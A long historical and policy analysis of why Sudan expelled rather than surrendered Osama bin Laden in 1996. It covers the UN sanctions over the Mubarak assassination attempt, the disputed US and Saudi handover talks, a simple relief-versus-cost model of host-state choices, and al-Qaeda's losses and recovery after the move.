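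Russia and China, which abstained both times, had good reason to doubt the evidence. Lavrov told the Council in April that one suspect might not be in Sudan and that, if so, the Council would need to take "other practical steps". In August he complained that nobody had followed up Interpol's proposals and that the Council knew nothing of the closed trial of the three prisoners whose statements Ethiopia's case rested on. Sudan had asked Ethiopia to admit the press and Sudanese diplomats to the trial, but Ethiopia replied that international law allowed closed hearings for national security and public order. According to Amnesty International, the three were sentenced to death on 20 September 1996, a month after the Council threatened the flight ban.

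China wanted the Council to encourage all sides to do more. It proposed amendments to the August text, which the sponsors did not accept, and warned that tighter sanctions might make the problem worse. Sudan had also invited the UN to investigate whether it was sheltering terrorists. An investigation could have tested both sides' claims, but Sudan complained that its invitations "had fallen on deaf ears".

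But neither Russia nor China had an answer to Henze's argument. Lavrov's approach suits a host that has lost track of fugitives through no fault of its own. If a host moves wanted men abroad to avoid handing them over, the same approach releases it from the obligation it violated. Henze's principle is sound, but applying it to Sudan required proof that officials had let the men go when they knew Ethiopia wanted them. Gnehm asserted this, but nobody gave the Council public proof.

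### The departures that Sudan reported

Sudan had no suspects to hand over, so it reported that other people had left. Yassin (1996) told the Council of bin Laden's departure in *Letter dated 31 May 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*. He recalled that some members had complained in April about suspected terrorists in Sudan, and he offered the expulsion as compliance with the Council's demands, but he did not say where bin Laden had gone.

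Yassin's longer report of 24 June covered four groups:

- Thirty-seven Egyptians had left. The only ones remaining held official posts, for example at the Egyptian embassy or in Egypt's irrigation offices.
- All the "Afghan Arabs", the Arab veterans of the Afghan war, had left.
- "The Arab investor Usamah Bin Ladin" had left on 19 May.
- Some Palestinians had left, and Sudan was reviewing the status of others with the Palestinian embassy.

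Yassin added that Sudan's records held no charges or evidence against any of these people. He wrote that the government had ended their stay to avoid accusations and suspicion.

The notes to *Sudan and the assassination attempt on President Mubarak in June 1995* describe the 37 Egyptians as deported. Yassin wrote more vaguely that they "have left" and that the government had taken measures to ensure the departure of certain groups, but he named no destination. Sudan gave Egypt a list of their names, but nothing in the report suggests that it handed over any of them. Unless some of them flew home to Cairo, this was a larger expulsion than bin Laden's, with even less information about where the people went.

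Such departures could satisfy only one of the Council's two main demands. The Council wanted the three suspects brought before an Ethiopian court, so their leaving Sudan made compliance harder. But it also wanted Sudan to stop giving "shelter and sanctuary to terrorist elements", which a government can do by expelling them. Bin Laden's expulsion complied with that second demand. The Council had not asked for his surrender, and it had not told Sudan to consider where the people it expelled would go or what they would do there.

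At least one of Sudan's accusers was willing to accept removal. Uganda's representative said in April that relations would improve if Sudan disarmed the Ugandan rebels on its soil and either confined their leaders or resettled them in a second country of asylum. Removal made sense for rebels who needed bases near the Ugandan border to raid across it, but much less sense for an organization like bin Laden's, which had companies and charities on several continents.

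### How much credit Sudan received

Under resolution 1054, the Security Council was to judge Sudan's compliance on the basis of facts established by the Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to Security Council resolution 1054 (1996)* (10 July 1996) lists each of the Council's demands with Sudan's answer but does not judge whether Sudan had complied. It does not name bin Laden, and records only Sudan's statement that it had "requested and effected the departure of a foreign national" about whom some countries had raised questions.

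By the August debate, Sudan was taking a harder line. Erwa told the Council that one suspect was in a part of Afghanistan outside the Afghan government's control and that another, known as Izzat, did not exist. "What is requested of Sudan now?" he asked. The boarding pass he mentioned belonged to a man whom Ethiopia accused of flying to Khartoum after the attack. His statement about it is hard to reconcile with the June report, in which Yassin wrote that investigators had found no evidence of the suspects' presence in Sudan.

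Most Council members acknowledged that Sudan had done something but gave it little credit. In resolution 1070 the Council merely took note of Sudan's letters. France's delegate called Sudan's efforts welcome but insufficient, and Italy's said they fell short of the Council's demand. Germany's representative wanted Sudan to provide all the information needed to try the suspects in Ethiopia, which was close to what Weston had proposed in April.

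Mubarak had met Bashir in Cairo on 23 June and their security chiefs had begun talks, but Egypt's ambassador said that his country's hopes "have been dashed". He accused Sudan of using the talks to give a false impression of progress, and called on it to break with all terrorist organizations, "not some but all".

Indonesia's ambassador was the most generous to Sudan. He said its efforts followed the spirit of the demand on terrorism and credited it with trying to "extradite" many possible perpetrators, although Sudan had claimed only to have made people leave. No delegate mentions bin Laden by name in the United Nations summary of the debate, so the expulsion that later mattered most seems to have gained Sudan almost nothing in the Council.

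### What became of the three suspects

None of the three is known to have stood trial in Ethiopia. Egypt said Hamza stayed in Afghanistan until the American strikes there in 1998 and then fled to Iran, VOA reported. In January 2005 Egypt's interior minister announced that Hamza was in Egyptian custody and would be retried, because an Egyptian court had sentenced him to death in his absence. The minister would not say which country had handed him over, according to Sudan Tribune's *Egypt has mastermind of assassination attempt on Mubarak in custody* (2005). An Egyptian security official and an Islamic activist had named Iran the month before, but Iran denied ever holding him. After Mubarak fell, an Egyptian court acquitted Hamza, Naharnet reported.

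Hamza thus remained free for almost nine years after the interview. Naharnet describes him as a military commander of the Islamic Group, which was implicated in the 1997 Luxor massacre, in which gunmen killed about 70 people, most of them tourists. This does not show that he had any part in it. But leaving Sudan left him able to command, which imprisonment in Ethiopia would have prevented.

The suspect known as Siraj went home by a different route. According to an account of the investigation that the United Nations (1996) circulated, his name was Husain Ahmed Shahit' Ali, and he left Addis Ababa for Khartoum a few hours after the attack. He is very probably Hussein Shamit, who spoke to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat about two years after Egypt's 2011 revolution. Shamit said that he had fled from Afghanistan to Iran after the September 2001 attacks and lived there in hiding. He also said that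 everyone who took part in the operation was Egyptian, whereas Sudan had insisted in January 1996 that the man who landed from Addis Ababa was Ethiopian.

Airport police in Cairo arrested Shamit when he arrived from Iran by way of Turkey with his wife and five children, according to Egypt Independent. He was later pardoned and tried to stand for parliament, but the authorities barred him because he had not done military service. When he gave the interview, he was finishing the engineering degree he had abandoned decades earlier, and the three men convicted in Ethiopia were still on death row there.

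Izzat's fate is unclear. The investigators described him as Hamza's assistant and said he lived in Sudan, but Ethiopia never supplied a real name or a photograph. Khartoum's complaint about poor information was most reasonable in his case.

### Penalties and relief after the expulsion

Bin Laden's departure brought Sudan no early relief from the UN. Three months later, the Council threatened the flight ban and kept the diplomatic sanctions in force. Shortly before the 90 days ran out, Sudan's *Letter dated 11 November 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (United Nations, 1996) described the country's search for the suspects and warned that a ban would harm civilians. The ban never took effect, but probably not as a reward for bin Laden's departure.

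US policy became harsher in November 1997, when President Clinton froze the Sudanese government's assets in the United States and banned most trade with the country. He cited Sudan's continued support for terrorism, its efforts to destabilize its neighbours, and human rights abuses that included slavery.

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. US officials said the factory was linked to bin Laden and to the production of a chemical used in nerve gas, but both claims remain disputed. The notes to *Sudan and the assassination attempt on President Mubarak in June 1995* quote Henry Jobe, the American who designed the plant, as saying that it was intended only for pharmaceuticals. The notes also describe its owner, Salah Idris, as a businessman close to Sudan's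 ruling party. US missiles struck camps in Afghanistan the same day, so in response to the bombings the United States attacked both the country that was harboring bin Laden and the one that had made him leave.

The Council lifted its sanctions on 28 September 2001, by 14 votes to none with the United States abstaining. Egypt and Ethiopia had already told the Council that they supported this, although Sudan had never delivered the suspects. American counterterrorism officials had been talking to Khartoum since 2000, and the attacks of 11 September made Sudan's cooperation far more valuable to Washington. Sudan got the sanctions lifted more by repairing relations with its accusers and cooperating against terrorism than by satisfying the original demand.

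The United States took much longer, lifting most of its 1997 trade sanctions in 2017 and removing Sudan from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in December 2020, more than 24 years after bin Laden left. By then the army had overthrown Bashir, and a new government had agreed to pay $335 million to American victims of terrorism, including victims of the 1998 embassy bombings. Although the bombings took place two years after Sudan expelled bin Laden, US courts had held Sudan liable for them because it had helped al-Qaeda while hosting him.

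Most of the penalties on Sudan had grounds other than bin Laden, though a host government could conclude from them that expulsion brings no benefit. Sudan had not produced the three suspects, its neighbours still accused it of arming rebels, and the war in the south went on. The 1997 sanctions would quite possibly have come whatever Khartoum did about bin Laden. Keeping him might have done the government far more harm, as it did the Taliban, who came under UN sanctions in 1999 and lost power in 2001, while Bashir ruled until 2019.

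Outside governments faced a dilemma over how much credit to give a host for expelling a suspect. Full credit would encourage hosts to send wanted people to another haven, while no credit would give a host that cannot or will not surrender someone less reason to expel him. The Council could have reduced this problem by stating in advance how much relief Sudan would receive for expelling a suspect, for supplying information about his whereabouts, and for delivering him to a court, but it left Sudan to guess.

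In October 1999 the Council set stricter terms for the Taliban. In resolution 1267 it demanded that they turn bin Laden over to authorities in a country where he had been indicted, or in one that would either send him to such a country or bring him to justice itself. Letting him leave for another haven would not have met that demand.

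## Why Khartoum expelled bin Laden and did not surrender him

No government is known to have demanded in the spring of 1996 that Sudan hand over bin Laden, as the Security Council later demanded of the Taliban. The United States and Saudi Arabia both wanted him out of Sudan, but neither was ready to take him. In theory, Sudan could send him to an American court, return him to Saudi Arabia, pass him to a third country, keep him under watch, or expel him. Foreign governments ruled out the first four options, either by refusing them or by not asking for them.

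### The talks of February to May 1996

The Sudanese approached a US government that had recently hardened its position towards them. In the fall of 1995 the Clinton administration reviewed its Sudan policy, and the White House, with vocal support in Congress, set out to pressure and isolate the regime. The 9/11 Commission's *911Report Notes*, the source notes to its final report, cite Susan Rice for this account. Rice was on the National Security Council (NSC) staff and favoured pressuring and isolating Sudan. On 6 February 1996 the US embassy in Khartoum suspended operations, and Ambassador Carney moved to Nairobi. The CIA's Africa Division then did much of the talking with the Sudanese.

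Major General Elfatih Erwa, Sudan's minister of state for defence and main envoy, met US officials several times in and around Washington during the winter and spring. Barton Gellman, the Washington Post reporter who broke the story in 2001, described a meeting at a Hyatt hotel in Arlington, Virginia, between a confidant of President Bashir and two CIA case officers. Bashir wanted Sudan off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to Princeton University's *Government let bin Laden slip, Gellman says* (2002).

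The Americans presented eight demands to test whether Sudan would cooperate. The 9/11 Commission staff found that only one concerned bin Laden, and it asked for intelligence about his contacts in Sudan, not for his arrest or expulsion. Carney, meanwhile, was pressing for expulsion, as instructed. A Sudanese official who heard both messages would have concluded that the Americans saw bin Laden as one problem among several and that his departure would satisfy them. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) likewise describes the expulsion as Sudan's positive response to an American request.

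Sudan was also still talking secretly to the Saudis. In early May the CIA received reports that bin Laden might be about to leave. An official later called the reports "very spotty", and they led to no plan to seize him. The Sudanese government faxed Carney the news about two days after bin Laden left. Evans (1996), in *World-wide hunt is on for terrorist leader*, reported the following month that Sudanese officials would not say where he had gone, while Arabic newspapers had placed him in London, Ethiopia, Somalia and Afghanistan.

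### Trial in the United States

A presidential directive of June 1995, still US policy in 1996, made the return of fugitives for trial "a matter of the highest priority" in relations with any state that harbored them, but only if they were wanted for breaking US law. Where extradition was unavailable, US officials could ask the host state to help with a rendition.

Two other cases from the same period illustrate the procedure. In 1995 Pakistan helped the United States seize Ramzi Yousef, who had fled there after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and fly him back for trial. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a suspect in a plot to blow up American airliners, was living in Qatar. US officials waited for a New York grand jury to issue a sealed indictment, then asked the emir for help in January 1996. The Qataris reported that they had Mohammed under surveillance, asked for a plan that would hide their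 part in his capture, and then reported that he had disappeared. He later became a principal planner of the September 2001 attacks. The 9/11 Commission's staff could not establish whether anyone had warned him.

No indictment of bin Laden existed to start this procedure. Samuel Berger, then deputy national security adviser, recalled that the government's Counterterrorism and Security Group hypothetically discussed bringing him to the United States. A Justice Department representative reportedly objected that the government could not hold him without an indictment. Berger added that in 1996 he knew of no intelligence tying bin Laden to any act against an American. In 2001 he told the Washington Post that the FBI had also opposed the idea for lack of evidence.

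Much of the evidence against bin Laden emerged only after he had left Sudan. Jamal al-Fadl, the former business agent who became the main informant on al-Qaeda, walked into a US embassy a few months later. The grand jury indicted bin Laden under seal on 10 June 1998 for conspiring to attack US defence installations. According to the 9/11 Commission, even that spring, when the CIA was planning to capture bin Laden in Afghanistan, Berger thought the hard evidence was thin and worried that a jury might acquit him.

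Berger and Richard Clarke, the NSC official who chaired the counterterrorism group, nevertheless told the Commission that the lack of an indictment had made no difference. They believed Sudan would never have turned bin Laden over to a hostile country, so the idea was not worth pursuing. Clarke said that if Sudan had been serious, the United States would have worked something out. This explanation is convenient for both men because it shifts responsibility to Khartoum. It may be correct, but they had not tested it by asking for him. The legal difficulty is better documented and is enough to explain why Washington never made the request.

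### Saudi Arabia and other countries

Berger told the Washington Post that the administration's first choice had been to send bin Laden "some place where justice is more 'streamlined'". Mail & Guardian's *US plan to arrest Bin Laden in 1996 fell apart* (2001), an agency summary of the Post's story, identifies the place as Saudi Arabia. One Clinton official admitted to "a fantasy" that the Saudis would quietly execute him. Miller's *Clinton Passed on Killing bin Laden?* (2008), an article for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's fact-checking project, reports that the administration spent ten weeks trying to persuade Riyadh to accept him.

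The 9/11 Commission found that Sudan offered to expel bin Laden to Saudi Arabia and asked the Saudis to pardon him. The Saudis refused to pardon him or allow him in the country, saying they had already revoked his citizenship. That was more a pretext than an obstacle, since the same government could have restored his citizenship. Mansoor Ijaz, an American financier who carried messages between Khartoum and Washington, thought the Saudis feared that bin Laden would plot against them at home.

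Other accounts describe a harsher proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Efforts to Get Bin Laden Detailed* (2001), also based on the Post's story, describes an offer to arrest him and place him in Saudi custody. That would have been a surrender, whereas a return under a pardon would have left him free in his own country, which is closer to an expulsion with a fixed destination. Khartoum may have proposed both at different times. If the Commission's version is right, though, the offer that Sudan certainly made was designed to protect bin Laden from punishment.

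The United States also asked other countries hostile to both Sudan and bin Laden whether they would take him. The Commission's staff do not name them, saying only that one was "apparently interested" and that no handover took place. From a CIA cable of 8 May, eleven days before bin Laden left, the Commission infers that the agency might have tried to find a way to apprehend him if another country had been willing to imprison him. So the idea perhaps failed because the interested country stopped short of agreeing to hold him, and it is doubtful that Sudan would have consented to the transfer anyway.

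US officials told the Sudanese they did not want bin Laden in Somalia and "regretfully acquiesced" in his leaving for Afghanistan, according to a reporter for the American political website Talking Points Memo who had been working on the story before September 2001. The head of the CIA's new bin Laden unit, however, considered the move a stroke of luck because the agency had recently revived its old contacts in Afghanistan.

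### Supervision inside Sudan

Ijaz claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Let Bin Laden Slip Away and Metastasize* that if Riyadh refused, the Sudanese would "baby-sit" bin Laden by monitoring his activities and associates. Voice of America's *Missed Opportunity in Sudan to Fight Terrorism?* reports that Sudanese intelligence officers later considered the expulsion a mistake because they had been able to watch him in Sudan.

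The argument has some merit, because bin Laden's companies depended on Sudanese permits and he lived within reach of the security services. The government also seems to have restrained what he said in public. In August 1996, three months after leaving Sudan, he published a call for war on American troops in Saudi Arabia. In it he complained that he had been prevented from addressing Muslims and gave thanks for a safe base in the Hindu Kush.

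But the would-be supervisors had let him run training camps and buy weapons under cover of his businesses, and some of them had very probably helped the men who attacked Mubarak. A foreign government could not have checked whether they were watching bin Laden or working with him. In December 1996 the CIA's Africa Division found no sign that Sudan's involvement with terrorism had decreased over the past year. It described Sudanese gestures of cooperation as "tactical retreats" meant to get sanctions lifted. Supervision would also have exposed Sudan to the charge that it was still giving him sanctuary, which the Security Council had told it to stop doing.

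Ijaz wrote that Khartoum gave up the idea of supervising bin Laden when it "capitulated to U.S. pressure" and asked him to leave. If so, Washington ruled out supervision by preferring expulsion. But the known accounts of a supervision offer date from after the September 2001 attacks, when Sudan had a strong incentive to present the expulsion as an American mistake.

### The disputed offer to Washington

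Erwa later claimed that he had offered to hand bin Laden to the United States. American officials denied it, and the dispute became bitter after the September 11 attacks because it seemed to bear on whether the Clinton administration could have prevented them. Erwa had represented a government that wanted to get off the terrorism list, and his story made Sudan look cooperative and Washington negligent.

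Lawrence Wright, who interviewed Erwa for his history *The Looming Tower*, believed him. According to Miller, Wright pointed out that the best-known people to deny the offer had not been at the meeting. Clinton, Berger and Clarke were not there, but the CIA officer who held one-on-one discussions with Erwa was. That officer, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "Mark", said in 2004 that Erwa had never offered to expel bin Laden to the United States or to render him to another country.

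Mark had an interest too, since he would have been the official who missed the offer. He also distrusted the people he dealt with, and told the Commission that the supposed moderates in Khartoum "were just flat-out lying". An officer with that view might well have dismissed a vague hint and forgotten it. Gellman's account is consistent with this. He reported a suggestion that Sudan "might hand over bin Laden if asked nicely enough", but added that it was not at all clear Sudan would have done so.

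Ijaz's claims are weaker than they first appear. He wrote in December 2001 that Bashir had "offered the arrest and extradition of Bin Laden", which many readers took to mean extradition to the United States. But a few paragraphs later he described the February 1996 offer as extradition to Saudi Arabia or, failing that, supervision. The first contact he dates and links to his own efforts is an August 1996 letter from Turabi to Clinton, and he saw Sudan's intelligence files in October. Bin Laden was in Afghanistan by then, so Ijaz probably knew of the February talks only from what Sudanese officials told him.

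Ijaz had supported Clinton politically, so he was not an obvious partisan. But he had spent two years arguing unsuccessfully for engagement with Khartoum, and an account in which Washington ignored good offers vindicated him. In November 1997 the New York Times observed that his advocacy had achieved little, according to SourceWatch's *Mansoor Ijaz/Sudan*.

The best evidence for the offer seemed to come from Clinton. On 15 February 2002 he told the Long Island Association, a New York business group, that the Sudanese had wanted America to deal with them again. He said that bin Laden had committed no crime against America by 1996, and that "I did not bring him here" because there were no grounds for holding him. Clinton said he had therefore pleaded with the Saudis to take bin Laden, but they thought he was "a hot potato".

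Clinton's critics treated this as a confession. The Washington Times' *Clinton caught* (2004) repeated a report by the website NewsMax that the tape disproved his later denial. Clinton told the Commission on 8 April 2004 that he had "misspoken" and had wrongly repeated press stories, and that Sudan had never offered to turn bin Laden over. He had a clear motive to retract his statement, since the Commission was examining whether his administration had missed chances to stop al-Qaeda.

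The speech proves less than either side in the quarrel assumed. "I did not bring him here" certainly suggests that Clinton thought he could have, but he did not say that Sudan had made an offer. As he described, his officials did discuss whether they could hold bin Laden and did try to get the Saudis to take him. He could have remembered these events this way even if Sudan had offered nothing. His explanation about press stories is also believable, because the Post had published its account only four months earlier.

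Berger acknowledged that officials had debated whether they had the evidence for an indictment, but said the debate "was not pursuant to an offer by the Sudanese". He and Clarke had their reputations to defend. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Berger was under investigation for removing classified counterterrorism papers from the National Archives when the Commission published its report in July 2004, but that Lee Hamilton, one of the Commission's leaders, said this did not affect the report's integrity. In an earlier Washington Times article (2003), former NSC staff members, who were also defending their own work, had attacked the story as an old and false Sudanese claim.

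Outsiders made two further arguments against the offer. Reeves (2001), in *Washington Post reports on Khartoums plan to bomb the US embassy*, argued that nobody had given the Americans a credible motive for refusing intelligence on al-Qaeda. This may be a fair point about files, but it is weak for bin Laden himself, because American officials did not think they could lawfully hold him. Sudan did not need an American indictment to imprison bin Laden, and a reply to Ijaz in the Los Angeles Times (2001) raised the harder question of why Khartoum had not detained the terrorists in Sudan if it really thought they were dangerous.

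The 9/11 Commission found "no credible evidence" that Sudan had offered to hand bin Laden over to the United States. This finding carries more weight than any individual denial because the Commission had access to government documents and spoke to people on different sides of the policy dispute, including Ijaz and Carney. But it still relies heavily on Americans' memories. The supporting note cites no interview with Erwa and quotes only one CIA officer on the meetings. Some records that could help are closed. The Clinton Library holds notes from a meeting of senior officials on Sudan on 22 February 1996, but in 2014 it still listed most of the relevant papers from the NSC's intelligence, legal and counterterrorism offices as closed on national security grounds.

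On this evidence, Sudan probably made a real proposal to the Saudis and at most a hint to the Americans. The Talking Points Memo reporter independently confirmed the Saudi part of the story but not the American part. Miller suggests that Erwa may instead have made an offer he did not mean. Either way, the United States did not ask for bin Laden or test whether Sudan would surrender him.

### Relief and cost

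Khartoum's choice makes sense without assuming that it was especially devious or especially loyal to its guest. A host under pressure can compare expulsion and surrender by the relief each would bring and the cost each would impose. Let R be the relief from pressure that the host expects and C the cost to the host. It prefers expulsion when

R(expulsion) − C(expulsion) > R(surrender) − C(surrender).

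Rearranging the terms gives a more useful form. The host surrenders the actor only if the extra relief from doing so is greater than the extra cost:

R(surrender) − R(expulsion) > C(surrender) − C(expulsion).

If the states applying the pressure ask only that the actor leave, they will give the host the same relief whether it expels or surrenders the actor. The host then chooses whichever act harms it less. For expulsion to be better than keeping the actor, the relief must also outweigh the harm expulsion does to the host.

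An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can become. Suppose expulsion does the host 2 units of harm and surrender does 6, while either brings 5 units of relief. Expulsion leaves the host 3 units better off, and surrender leaves it 1 unit worse off. The host would prefer surrender only if the relief for it rose above 9 units. Now suppose there is only an even chance that another state will take the prisoner, and that the host suffers the full harm of arresting him either way but gets relief only if he is taken. The promised relief would then have to exceed 18 units. A state that demands surrender without preparing to receive the prisoner therefore makes its demand much harder to meet.

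Surrendering bin Laden was probably much riskier for Sudan than expelling him. No Sudanese official is known to have explained these risks, so they have to be inferred. Bin Laden had armed followers in the country who might have retaliated. Sudan had also sheltered the Abu Nidal organization, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to The Washington Institute's *In the War against Terrorism, Where Goes Sudan?* (2001). Such groups would have wondered whether they would be handed over next. Bin Laden could also have told his captors about al-Qaeda's dealings with the Sudanese government. Fadl's testimony in New York later showed how much a former insider could reveal about those dealings, and bin Laden knew far more than Fadl.

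Expulsion avoided most of this. Bin Laden worked with the Sudanese government to arrange safe passage and possibly money for the journey. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, his patron Turabi persuaded the ruling party to expel him, without bin Laden's knowledge, in the hope of improving Sudan's reputation. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account, in which bin Laden's position weakened as Bashir's supporters displaced Turabi's, though Turabi, as he lost power, might also have given up a client who had become a liability. If EBSCO is right, expelling bin Laden caused the government little political trouble at home.

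Nobody had promised Sudan much for surrendering bin Laden. Carney complained that the NSC's hard line offered no "carrots" to Sudanese moderates who might have cooperated, and the State Department's desk officer for Sudan agreed that Washington should have reopened the embassy. Erwa said that the United States could never decide whether to help Khartoum or hit it, and thought that it "wanted to do both". Rice and the CIA answered that Sudan's conduct did not match its words, and Rice noted that al-Qaeda kept a presence there even after bin Laden had left. Sudan had given the Americans little reason to trust it, but without a stated reward it had no reason to accept the worse consequences of handing him over.

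### Carlos the Jackal and the Libyan militants

Sudan had surrendered a wanted man before. In August 1994 it let French agents take Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, the Venezuelan known as Carlos the Jackal, to Paris after Sudanese security men seized him in Khartoum. He was behind some of the best-known terrorist attacks of the 1970s and 1980s. A French court had convicted him in his absence in 1992 of murdering two French security officers and an informer in 1975, and another French court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 1997.

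The conditions for surrender were much better in Carlos's case. France wanted him in custody, had already convicted him, and sent people to collect him. If Sudan had put him on a plane to another haven, it would have gained little or nothing from Paris. Sudan also risked little by giving him up, because he was an ageing Marxist with few friends left and no following among Sudan's Islamists. What Sudan received in return remains disputed. French officials denied any bargain, while the press reported intelligence and diplomatic favours. Even without a specific payment, Khartoum could hope for goodwill from a permanent member of the Security Council. France was among those that later argued for mild sanctions, though there is no proof that this was connected to the surrender.

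When Libya demanded an end to sanctuary for its enemies, Sudan expelled the Libyans in bin Laden's organization. Nothing in the Commission's account, which relies on the trial testimony of the former al-Qaeda member L'Houssaine Kherchtou, suggests that Sudan arrested them or handed them to Libya. Expelling them met the demand as the Commission describes it, so handing them over would have done little more to relieve Libyan pressure. It would also have been dangerous, because the men belonged to an armed network whose leader still lived in Khartoum.

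| | Carlos, 1994 | Libyan militants, about 1995–96 | Bin Laden, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pressing state wanted | Custody | An end to sanctuary | Departure |
| State ready to take custody | France | Libya, presumably | None confirmed |
| Likely cost of surrender to Sudan | Low | High | High |
| Result | Surrender | Expulsion | Expulsion |

All three outcomes fit the inequality, but three cases are a weak test, especially when what the regime stood to lose has to be guessed after the event. Ideology could explain the same pattern. On that view, the regime sold a Marxist to France and protected Islamists from their enemies. The two explanations are hard to separate because shared ideology is one reason a regime loses by surrendering someone, but they differ on whether a better offer could have worked. A large enough reward might have bought bin Laden's surrender if Sudan was weighing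 its losses against its gains, but no plausible reward would have done so if loyalty came first, which was roughly what Berger and Clarke believed.

Sudan's refusal to extradite the three suspects in the attack on Mubarak lends some support to Berger and Clarke, because the Security Council had explicitly demanded their surrender. But those men could have incriminated Sudanese officials in an attempt to kill a president, so giving them up was exceptionally risky. A fair test of whether Sudan would surrender bin Laden would have required an indictment, a country ready to hold him, and a stated reward for Sudan, none of which Washington had in place in May 1996.

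## What al-Qaeda lost by moving and how it recovered

The 9/11 Commission judged that bin Laden was weaker when he reached Afghanistan than at any time since his first years in the war against the Soviet Union. Just under 27 months later, al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies on the same morning. Leaving Sudan seriously harmed him, but most of the harm was temporary, and he eventually gained more from Afghanistan than he had from Sudan.

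### The flight to Jalalabad

According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, bin Laden and his associates leased a jet from Ariana, the Afghan state airline. It left Khartoum on 19 May 1996, refuelled in the United Arab Emirates and landed at Jalalabad in eastern Afghanistan. Bin Laden's family, bodyguards and some of al-Qaeda's founding members flew with him, and dozens of other militants followed on later flights. But Evans reported that, according to bin Laden's London spokesman, bin Laden left on his own private jet with several wives and children and 20 fighters.

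Bin Laden's stop in the Emirates was probably the best chance to intercept him, since that country was on good terms with the United States. But Sudan's notice reached the Americans about two days too late, and the Commission's staff could not establish whether any US official had considered stopping him.

Pakistan mattered more to the move than the Emirates did. The Commission thinks bin Laden could hardly have returned to Afghanistan if Pakistan had disapproved. Pakistan's military intelligence service probably knew he was coming, and its officers may have helped him travel. The United States had objected to Somalia, but otherwise the governments that wanted him out of Sudan had left his destination to him, Khartoum and probably Islamabad.

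Bin Laden moved to Jalalabad in May 1996 without an invitation from the Taliban, the Islamist movement that then held much of Afghanistan but neither Jalalabad nor Kabul. He probably chose Jalalabad because the council of Islamic leaders that ran the surrounding province had no serious ambition to rule the country. He lodged with Younis Khalis, who led one of the main factions from the Soviet war, and stayed in touch with Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, a militant opponent of the Taliban. In Sudan a government had protected him, but for his first few months in Afghanistan he had only local commanders.

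### What the move cost

Sudan cancelled the registration of bin Laden's main companies and then put some of them up for public sale. A senior al-Qaeda prisoner claimed that the Sudanese government had seized everything bin Laden owned there. The 9/11 Commission reports both accounts but does not estimate his total losses.

In *Owens v. Republic of Sudan* (2017), a ruling on lawsuits by victims of the embassy bombings, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit put bin Laden's investment in a partly state-owned Islamic bank at $50 million. That figure is a poor guide to what he lost, because it is the amount he had paid in and some of his companies were short of funds well before he left.

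In the summer of 1996, State Department analysts wrote that Afghanistan might be an ideal haven for bin Laden if he could keep running his businesses and financial networks, according to Fox News' *Documents Show State Department Warned Clinton About Bin Laden*. The prisoner's account of a near-total loss fits better with what followed, because bin Laden lived on donations in Afghanistan. The account also suggests that Khartoum made money from the expulsion, although it could have seized the same property after arresting him.

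He also lost the services of a friendly state. The D.C. Circuit relied on findings that tax and customs privileges had helped al-Qaeda's firms nearly monopolize the export of several crops. Sudan had given hundreds of passports to al-Qaeda members who could no longer travel safely on their own countries' papers. A witness described 15 to 20 uniformed soldiers who guarded bin Laden and his colleagues, and an expert said Sudanese intelligence had foiled an attempt to kill him in 1994.

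The number of followers bin Laden lost is unknown. The Commission writes that some members used the return to Afghanistan to go their own way, and that many of these cut ties with al-Qaeda while others kept cooperating with it.

The two most damaging defections stemmed from events before the move. Jamal al-Fadl, the business agent who became an American informant, had skimmed about $110,000 from bin Laden. He resented earning $500 a month when some of the Egyptians earned $1,200. L'Houssaine Kherchtou broke with bin Laden after being told there was no money for his wife's caesarean. Both men later testified in American courts, and Fadl gave US intelligence its first detailed picture of al-Qaeda. In this respect, financial pressure on al-Qaeda in Sudan helped its enemies more than bin Laden's expulsion did.

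Al-Qaeda also lost its military chief, Abu Ubaidah al-Banshiri. Most senior figures had gone to Afghanistan, but Banshiri had stayed in Kenya to supervise the cell there. He drowned in a ferry accident on Lake Victoria a few days after bin Laden landed in Jalalabad. He was one of the group's ablest and most popular leaders, and bin Laden had to find someone else to oversee the East African cells and their planned operations. The accident had nothing to do with the expulsion, so attributing all of al-Qaeda's troubles in June 1996 to Sudan's decision would overstate its effect.

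### What survived

Al-Qaeda's cells and offices outside Sudan mostly survived. It kept its Nairobi cell, where Wadi al-Hage, an American citizen who had handled money for bin Laden in Sudan, took over as manager. It also kept its base in London and its offices elsewhere in Europe, the Balkans and the Caucasus, and went on working with armed groups from Morocco to Yemen. The Sudanese government controlled none of these, so its expulsion order did not affect them.

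Throughout his years in Sudan, bin Laden kept guesthouses and training camps in Afghanistan and Pakistan. They were part of a larger network that various groups used to prepare fighters for Tajikistan, Kashmir and Chechnya. When he lost his haven in Sudan, he could return to Afghanistan, where he already had buildings, staff and friends.

Most of the leadership stayed with bin Laden. In a Los Angeles Times article, Mansoor Ijaz, the financier who carried messages between Khartoum and Washington, wrote that the men who left with him included al-Zawahiri, Hage, Mamdouh Salim and two men whom US authorities later accused over the embassy bombings, Saif al-Adel and Fazul Abdullah Mohammed. His list may be partly wrong. The Commission describes Hage and then Fazul, whom it calls Harun Fazul, as running the Nairobi cell in 1997, so if they did fly to Afghanistan, they must have gone back to Kenya.

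Some of al-Qaeda's people remained in Sudan. In December 1998 the CIA reported that a bin Laden associate there was sending materials to Afghanistan. The expulsion had stripped bin Laden of his companies and his state protection, so the State Department was unfair to call it a "symbolic gesture" in its 1998 terrorism report. But the department had reason to doubt that Khartoum had expelled the whole organization.

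### The recovery, 1996 to 1998

In his August 1996 call for war on American troops, bin Laden condemned the Saudi monarchy and praised earlier attacks on Americans, including the 1983 bombing that killed 241 US Marines in Beirut. He was evidently not afraid to speak out, but he needed no money or camps to publish the call, so it is weak evidence of how far al-Qaeda had recovered.

Bin Laden came under Taliban rule because the Taliban conquered the place where he lived, taking Jalalabad and then Kabul in September 1996. A Taliban envoy told US officials in Washington in December 1997 that bin Laden had already been in Afghanistan as a guest of the previous regime. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified US records, describes a State Department cable on the meeting.

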